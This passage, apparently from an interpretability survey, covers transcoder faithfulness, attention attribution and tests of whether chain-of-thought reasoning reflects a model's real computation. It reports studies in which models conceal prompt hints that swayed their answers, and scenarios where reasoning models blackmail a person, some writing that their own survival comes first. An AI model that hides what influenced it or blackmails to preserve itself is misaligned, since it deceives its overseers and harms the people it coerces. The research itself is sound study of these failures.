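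Some of the agreement is also automatic, since constrained patching nearly guarantees that a direct edge will pass its test. Multiplying the source feature's activation *a* by M changes what it writes by (M − 1) × *a* times its decoder vectors. The target feature reads that change through the same frozen attention that the researchers used to calculate the edge, so its input changes by

(M − 1) × *a* × w = (M − 1) × edge weight

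If the patch ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input, this result is guaranteed. So when suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas", part of the effect may only repeat the calculation that produced the graph. The switch to "Sacramento" is better evidence because the rest of the original model had to produce the right capital from "California".

### How a transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) carry an extra risk because their features can write to every later layer. This removes repeated features from the graph but may also remove real steps. On the Zagreb and Copenhagen prompt, per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if this exchange also happens in the original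 model.

In February 2026, a small research team demonstrated the problem in a model whose weights they had set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron,

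i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the true circuit is known: the inputs determine e, f, g and h, which determine i.

The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four combinations that make the result true and wrote the correct values to both layers. The other four each detected an equal pair and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

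A one-step solution exists because a single unit can detect a whole combination of inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such units, one for each true combination, give the correct result without calculating e, f, g or h.

The CLT's graph therefore runs straight from the inputs to the result. In the real model, if researchers stop the second layer from reading e, f, g and h, then i is always ReLU(−1) = 0. The same intervention doesn't change the CLT's result, because its features read only the original inputs. Per-layer transcoders can't skip the intermediate values this way, since a first-layer feature can't write to the second layer's output. When the team trained per-layer transcoders on the same model, the second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

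The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The joined vector has a length of √2, so with the penalty's constants set to 1, the penalty is tanh(√2), or 0.89. For two separate features that each write to one layer, the total penalty would be 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. Writing to another layer with an already active feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

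### Signs of the same bias in real models

The team also trained transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the output, whereas every layer contributed a similar amount in per-layer graphs.

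The two tools can also suggest different explanations. Gemma-2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a common software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed one group of features for words such as "sell" and "selling", and a second group for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group isn't specific to the licence, since it was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the team suppressed it, the model wrote "selling" instead, and a similar change occurred with a made-up licence. The CLT graph had no matching features and connected the answer mostly to the first two layers.

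In the per-layer graph, the model appears to combine general grammar with some memorised text, while in the CLT graph it appears simply to look the phrase up. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the CLT graph could be right and the per-layer transcoders could have added a step the model doesn't perform. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, and differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. But the verb features do affect the original model's output, and the CLT graph leaves them out.

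One reader of the work argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and asked the team for an example. The team replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. The simple four-unit solution does provide an example of wrong predictions. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the real model gives e = 2 and i = 1, while all four units give 0. The trained CLT has different weights and might behave differently.

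Another reader thought the licence example might only show that this particular CLT had missed a feature. A third reader had already tried the fix the team considered most promising, which penalises each feature separately for every layer it writes to. In CLTs for Qwen3 models, the change made little difference to how the active features were distributed across layers.

### Why the model attended where it did

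Circuit tracing freezes attention, so some graphs leave out the most important part of the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* with "Sally". The original graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with a method called query-key attribution. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing its vector with the vector at the current position. If x is the vector at the current position (the query side) and y is the vector at the earlier one (the key side), the score is

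score = xᵀ W y

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to write both vectors as sums of features. If feature *i* has an activation of aᵢ on the query side, feature *j* has an activation of bⱼ on the key side, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. A model has many heads, so the researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. With transcoders this would be impractical, because a signal can pass through a different head at every layer. If each layer has 16 heads, a signal crossing ten layers could pass through any head or skip attention at each layer, which gives 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion.

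To avoid this, the researchers build the graph from autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But this makes the MLPs nonlinear again, so an edge that passes through one may hold only for the prompt being traced.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, one set of heads copied to the first "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Later heads attended from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts.

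The method also partly explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Features for "correct answer" were active on 1945, and certain heads tended to attend to them. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. The researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

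When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded when the colour and the object matched, and others responded when they didn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, with no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum.

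Query-key attribution explains a position's attention score, but positions compete for attention, so the full explanation may also depend on why other positions scored lower. Researchers still have to look for such effects manually.

OpenMOSS, the group behind Neuronpedia's attention graphs, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. For attention it uses Lorsa, a sparse substitute. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* because one attention behaviour can be spread over several heads. In a two-layer model with both kinds of replacement, He and colleagues recovered the circuit for repeating the word that followed the current one earlier in the text, but the model was too limited to reveal much else.

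Lin and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B graphs come from a larger model of this kind, which OpenMOSS calls a complete replacement model. But replacing attention makes more of the graph depend on trained substitutes, so researchers need to test those substitutes for faithfulness too. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers and found that errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. In a separate Transformer Circuits Thread note, Anthropic describes early signs that such replacements can work, but calls the results messy and suspects that its training setup was part of the cause.

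### Tracing the original model instead

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, a way to make transcoders more faithful. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how a small change in each input would affect each output. Training can penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's, so that the two respond similarly to small input changes as well as producing similar outputs.

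In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 existing transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own neurons. They found that many features are nearly copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that closely match the neuron's own. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features account for 58% to 83% of feature activity. The researchers also compared Jacobians for Gemma 3 4B and found that the transcoders' agreement with the original MLPs comes mostly from the neuron-like features.

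These features are also more likely to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. But with a million features, fewer than half of those that reappeared matched neurons, so larger transcoders may find some stable structure that isn't visible in single neurons.

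Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from only the most active neurons. With a simple linear correction trained for each layer, its predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' predictions were, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, transcoders were much better at representing narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while neurons almost never were.

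In a project at the research organisation Transluce, Arora and colleagues built neuron circuits without a trained stand-in. Nothing has to be reconstructed, so there are no error nodes. They freeze nonlinear parts of the model when they estimate each neuron's influence, much as circuit tracing does, but they test the resulting circuit in the original model. The method also worked for connections, since they started from the 1,000 most influential neurons, kept about 100,000 connections and still got a faithfulness above 0.8 on subject–verb agreement.

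Such a circuit is faithful but far too large to read. The researchers picked the neurons in the Dallas diagram by hand, after manually excluding 12 others from their circuits, so the diagram depends on human choices just as one made of supernodes does.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the model itself. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections and researchers can follow them directly. Neuronpedia now has a viewer for the MLPs of one such model, which was trained only on Python code. One of the model's neurons has a strongly positive activation for the keyword "for" and a strongly negative one for the function "sorted", so users need to examine both positive and negative activations. Lin and colleagues warn that the viewer hasn't been fully validated.

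Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are studying individual weights in the same model. They set a weight to zero, see where the predictions change, and try to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. This is a demanding test of an explanation. But a circuit in a small model built to be readable is only one way of doing a task, and a model such as Claude may do it differently.

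### When several circuits fit

Testing explanations in the original model doesn't guarantee that only one will fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with no error, and more than one valid interpretation of the same circuit.

Similar problems arise in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search algorithm found different circuits when given different example inputs for the same task, but the circuits did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable. A researcher who reports only one of several interchangeable circuits gives an incomplete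 account. If the circuits aren't interchangeable, the reported mechanism may depend on the method as much as on the model.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a kind of experiment that researchers often use as evidence for a circuit. For example, Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a *Lion King* riddle whose answer was Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the model's answer to Simba, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz asked whether every neuron in such a group is necessary. He chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

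In his first experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small Qwen model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed hardly anything. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they supported the answer without carrying information about a particular city, which a comparison with random neurons alone would not have shown.

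He then wrote two-step questions like the one about *The Lion King*. For each, he copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step, such as who the main character is, to see whether the model would give that answer instead.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | Questions where two separate subsets each worked |
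|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model had only a weak preference for the right answer. Yavuz noticed this pattern after seeing some of the data, so it needs a new test. He identified the separate subsets by comparing logits, without checking what the model would write. Part of the effect was simple disruption, since activations copied from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer.

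If two sets of neurons can each change an answer, both findings may be correct, because the model may contain backups, as with the six neurons that make it choose a vowel after "an". A successful intervention therefore shows one way to change the answer, not necessarily the only route the model uses.

### What a benchmark of circuits measures

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for locating the parts of a model that matter for a task. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, across four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

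Each method ranks the model's parts by importance. The benchmark keeps a fraction *p* of them, starting from the top, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Faithfulness F is the share of the original gap between the logits of the two answers that remains. The main score adds up faithfulness over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the parts to all of them:

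score = Σᵢ ½ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(Fᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁)

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out two flaws in the score. Faithfulness can be far above 1, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The score also depends mostly on large circuits, since half of its range covers circuits with 50% to 100% of the parts. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 in that half, as its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1.

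Their own method leads the benchmark with an average score of 5.6, ahead of the runner-up's 1.95. A circuit that exactly reproduced the original logit gap at every size would score about 1. The high scores therefore show that a method finds parts that strongly promote the right answer, not that it recovers the model's normal behaviour more exactly.

Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random number *k* of parts to keep and gives every part a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights add up to *k*. A part with a weight of 0.7 takes 70% of its activation from the original computation and 30% from the prompt with the other answer. Training raises the scores of the parts that help preserve the right answer. Because *k* keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size, with the smaller ones nested inside the larger.

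The researchers added a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method either beat integrated gradients, an older technique, or came close behind it, depending on which parts of the model the method ranked.

In the original benchmark these parts are attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them, so a good score shows where a computation happens but not what it consists of. The rankings seem to pick up mechanisms that related tasks share. For example, in Llama 3.1 8B the same two attention heads, in neighbouring layers, ranked highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months.

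## How can an answer be traced back through a written chain of thought?

Tracing a reasoning model's whole output with attribution graphs would require a separate graph for every token the model writes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a model that wrote an average of about 4,200 tokens per hard maths problem. Nobody could read that many graphs, so researchers also trace answers through the sentences the model writes.

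In theory, the sentences in a chain of thought could be an essential part of the computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a search whose length depends on the problem. A model that writes down its intermediate results can continue for as many steps as it needs. But a model might instead settle on an answer at once and then write reasoning that leads to it. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases without looking inside the model, by changing the prompt or the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

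### Planting a hint in the prompt

In a hint test, researchers add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they know the hint was at least one cause, and they can check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They showed models a few worked examples before each question, containing a bias such as a pattern in the position of the correct option. Lanham, Chen and colleagues recount in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that the models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the biased examples. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) notes a later criticism that such examples are artificial.

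In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of mention only modestly before the gains levelled off.

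Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from the same two sources. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that option.
4. Have a judge decide whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

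The result is

faithfulness rate = influenced cases with an acknowledgement / all influenced cases

One kind of hint reordered the options without adding any text that a model could mention, so Young left it out of the main count. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

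DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that the judge applied a looser standard. There is also some noise in the selection of cases because each condition was run only once, so a few answers may have switched to the hinted option for reasons other than the hint.

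Users who see only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero.

### How the count depends on the judge

One of the hints attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. It changed the answer in 2,034 cases, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 1,097 of them, so the faithfulness rate is

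1,097 / 2,034 = 53.9%

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), scored the same cases differently. A program first searched each chain for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and accepted any match. A panel of three language models then voted on the remaining chains. This method accepted 1,978 cases, or about 97%.

| What the hint refers to | Influenced cases | Judge | Phrase search and panel |
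|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |
| All five | 10,276 | 70% | 83% |

For the professor hint, 883 cases passed only the phrase search and panel, while two passed only the judge. This is probably because Young instructed the judge to look for reasoning that depends on the hint, whereas the phrase search accepts any mention. If a model writes that the professor suggests B, then works through the problem and arrives at B, the phrase search would accept the chain, but a strict judge might decide that the professor's opinion played no part in the argument.

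The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases. Given how many cases each accepted overall, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with the judge. Young didn't compare either method with human labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. Faithfulness rates from studies that use different judges therefore can't show which models are more faithful. The broad pattern across types of hint is somewhat more reliable. When scored by the judge, models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved cheating, perhaps because their training encourages them to point out ethical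 problems.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

If a hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the explanation leaves out a cause, but the rest of it may still be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A chain of thought turns a computation spread over many layers and positions into a short narrative, so it must omit a lot.

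Researchers ran a hint test on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains failed. They then put the failed chains through other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis, and in many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the model had been using the text. In another, they trained the model to forget individual steps and then asked for an answer without any reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer for half or more of the chains they could test.

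Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether the hint would eventually appear. If *n* of the chains end in the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains hardly helped. The Gemma result is also less reassuring than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its chains would still score 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81, and a reader usually sees just one chain.

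A hint in the prompt can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this with 40 multiple-choice questions where the hint, a professor's opinion, often swayed the model. For each question, they chose a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence was decisive.

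The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. A reader could trace the answer back through every sentence of such a chain of thought without learning why the reasoning favored that answer.

The team used a related method to study hiring decisions. They gave Qwen3-8B the same résumé under names suggesting different ethnicities and genders, then grouped the sentences in its reasoning by meaning. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. The name affected which sentences the model wrote, which helps explain the bias in its decisions, even though models almost never mention such factors.

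### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a chat model of 175 billion parameters. In one of their questions, 30% of all Huhulians (a made-up people) own at least one TV, and 24% of these owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

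The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and had it continue from that point. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. It had evidently used the altered step instead of going back to the question.

In another test, the researchers cut the chain after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. For both tests, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. Their score was the area above the curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed.

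| Task | Cutting the chain | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

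The model relied on its written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On the logic questions, it used the text a good deal but gained almost no accuracy. It could answer nearly all of the easy science questions without the text. Even there, the written steps might correctly describe how the model reached its answer, because these tests measure whether the model depends on the text, not whether the text is accurate.

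Larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. The pattern also held for addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty.

Lanham and colleagues tested two ways written reasoning might help that don't depend on its meaning. First, the extra tokens might give the model more time to compute. When the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots, accuracy didn't improve, and on some tasks it fell slightly. Second, the wording might contain hidden information that helps the model. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. Both results come from a 2023 model whose chains averaged four sentences, so they may not apply to reasoning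 models that write thousands of tokens.

Researchers still use corruption tests. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a test with up to five altered versions of a chain, each with a corrupted step at a different position and everything after that step deleted. The deletion prevents later, correct steps from making up for the error. But it also removes sound reasoning that the model may have needed, so a changed answer could be due to either the corrupted step or the missing reasoning.

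A problem with all these tests is that the model didn't write the edited text and may treat it differently from its own. Macar and colleagues measured the difference in a scenario where an AI model can blackmail someone over an affair. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. The insertions barely changed how often the model blackmailed the person.

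The researchers then had the model continue its own reasoning many times and chose sentences with the meaning they wanted. These had much larger effects than the handwritten ones and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion, where the model visibly changed its plan after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of its own. The model often seems to have reacted to a handwritten sentence and then returned to its original plan. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the step may be irrelevant, or the model may have recovered from an edit that didn't fit.

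### Resampling from a sentence onward

Instead of editing a sentence, researchers can have the model write a different one. Bogdan and colleagues cut a chain just before a sentence S and have the model continue 100 times. They do the same with S included. From the first set, they keep only the continuations in which the next sentence differs in meaning from S, and then compare the two sets of answers:

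importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of continuations give 19 as the answer when S is present and the rest give 20, while with a different sentence only 40% give 19. The importance of S is then

0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 0.38

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. A base-16 digit normally corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first expected 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. From sentence 6 to sentence 12 of the chain of thought, the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply.

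The truncation test, in which the model has to answer immediately, would not show that sentence 13 is important. At that point the model had started the conversion but not finished it, so it couldn't yet give the right answer.

This difference affects which kinds of sentence appear to matter. Calculations had the largest effect when Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more when they resampled. This is probably because the calculations follow more or less automatically once the model has chosen a plan. However, the analysis covers only 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model, on maths problems that it solves about half the time.

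Resampling can miss a sentence's influence, because a model that skips the sentence may write the same thing later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the chain. They record how many attempts this takes and how much the final answer changes.

They applied this to blackmail by four reasoning models. In some chains, a model had written that its own survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. This idea was easy to remove, usually within four attempts, and removing it hardly changed the outcome, even though it looks like the motive for the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail were harder to remove and had more effect.

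The self-preservation sentences therefore seem to be mostly rationalisation. Self-preservation could still influence the behaviour, since the scenario could trigger that tendency inside the model even if the model doesn't write about it.

### A graph of written sentences

Resampling every sentence in a long chain takes a very large number of runs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a different method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which draws one graph for the whole response. The graph's nodes are tokens or sentences instead of features.

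To get the edges, the researchers estimate how much each sentence in the prompt or response influenced every later sentence of the response. One way is to blank out the earlier sentence and measure how much less likely the later one becomes. CAGE can also use gradients or attention weights, which require access to the model's internals. The researchers set negative influences to zero and rescale the rest, so that the influences on each written sentence sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, the total influence is the same sum over paths that circuit tracing uses to prune a graph:

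Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P and Q, and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Influence on | From P | From Q | From the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most earlier methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on the answer, which makes Q look three times as important as P. If we also count the paths through the reasoning step, the total for P is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and for Q it is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. P matters more, mostly because the model used it in the reasoning step.

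Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on small Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they mixed irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%. In another test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. CAGE did better in every reported comparison, but by smaller margins, averaging 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. The abstract describes the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, although the removal test is closer to what researchers usually mean by that word.

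Both tests check only the scores of the prompt sentences, not whether the paths through the written reasoning are correct, which is what someone tracing a chain of thought most needs to know. Ignoring negative influences may also hide important steps. If a model writes a sentence that counts against its eventual answer and then overcomes the objection, the graph probably won't show the conflict. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing this restriction made the results considerably worse, and they describe the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a picture of the internal computation.

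### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

In practice, people and automated judges usually read a chain of thought without running any of these tests. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined whether the text alone reveals which steps matter. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and *a* is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its eventual answer from *s*, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after it writes *a*. The researchers estimate both by sampling 50 continuations from each point. Unlike the KL divergence used by Bogdan and colleagues, the advantage shows whether a step moves the model towards the answer or away from it.

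In one geometry problem, the model considered whether it had made an error in setting up the problem, which didn't change its chance of reaching the final answer. In a very similar sentence, it considered whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. This sentence raised the chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. In maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without its extended thinking mode, only about 1.8% of steps qualified. With thinking mode on, the share was even lower.

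They then asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to pick out these steps from the text. They also trained versions of the same models for the task. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0.02 for random guessing. Because the importance estimates are noisy, the researchers also calculated a realistic upper limit on the score by measuring how well half of the continuations could predict the result from the other half.

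| | Chains with a wrong answer | Chains with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Upper limit | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the upper limit. Training made the judges considerably better at tracing wrong answers, perhaps because the model often made its mistake when stating the final answer, where it is easy to spot. Trained judges were still poor at finding the steps that led to a right answer, and larger ones did hardly better than smaller ones. All the judges were language models and most of the chains came from small models, so the results don't show how well a human expert could trace a stronger model's reasoning.

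The same measure exposes a weakness of hint tests. Du and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B judge 100 personal disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. When they added a cue suggesting otherwise, the model sided with the author in 95% of cases, up from 37%, and the share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the prompt had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. A model that mentioned the cue would pass a hint test even if nothing it wrote affected its answer.

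But a step with zero advantage can still matter. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical formula and reliably works out each part correctly. Resampling from any point leads to the same answer, so every step has an advantage of zero. Yet if the model had got one part wrong, its answer might have been wrong too. A corruption test could therefore identify a step as important when resampling does not, because it tests whether the answer depends on the step's content rather than whether the outcome was still open at that point.

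Neither test shows that the model uses a sentence the way a reader would understand it. The sentence about point A may have helped because the model followed up the suspicion in it, or because its particular words made a useful continuation more likely. Paraphrasing the sentence and resampling would help separate these explanations, because an effect that comes from the meaning should survive a change of wording. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to find out how it turned that meaning into an answer.

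## Can a model's activations be translated directly into words?

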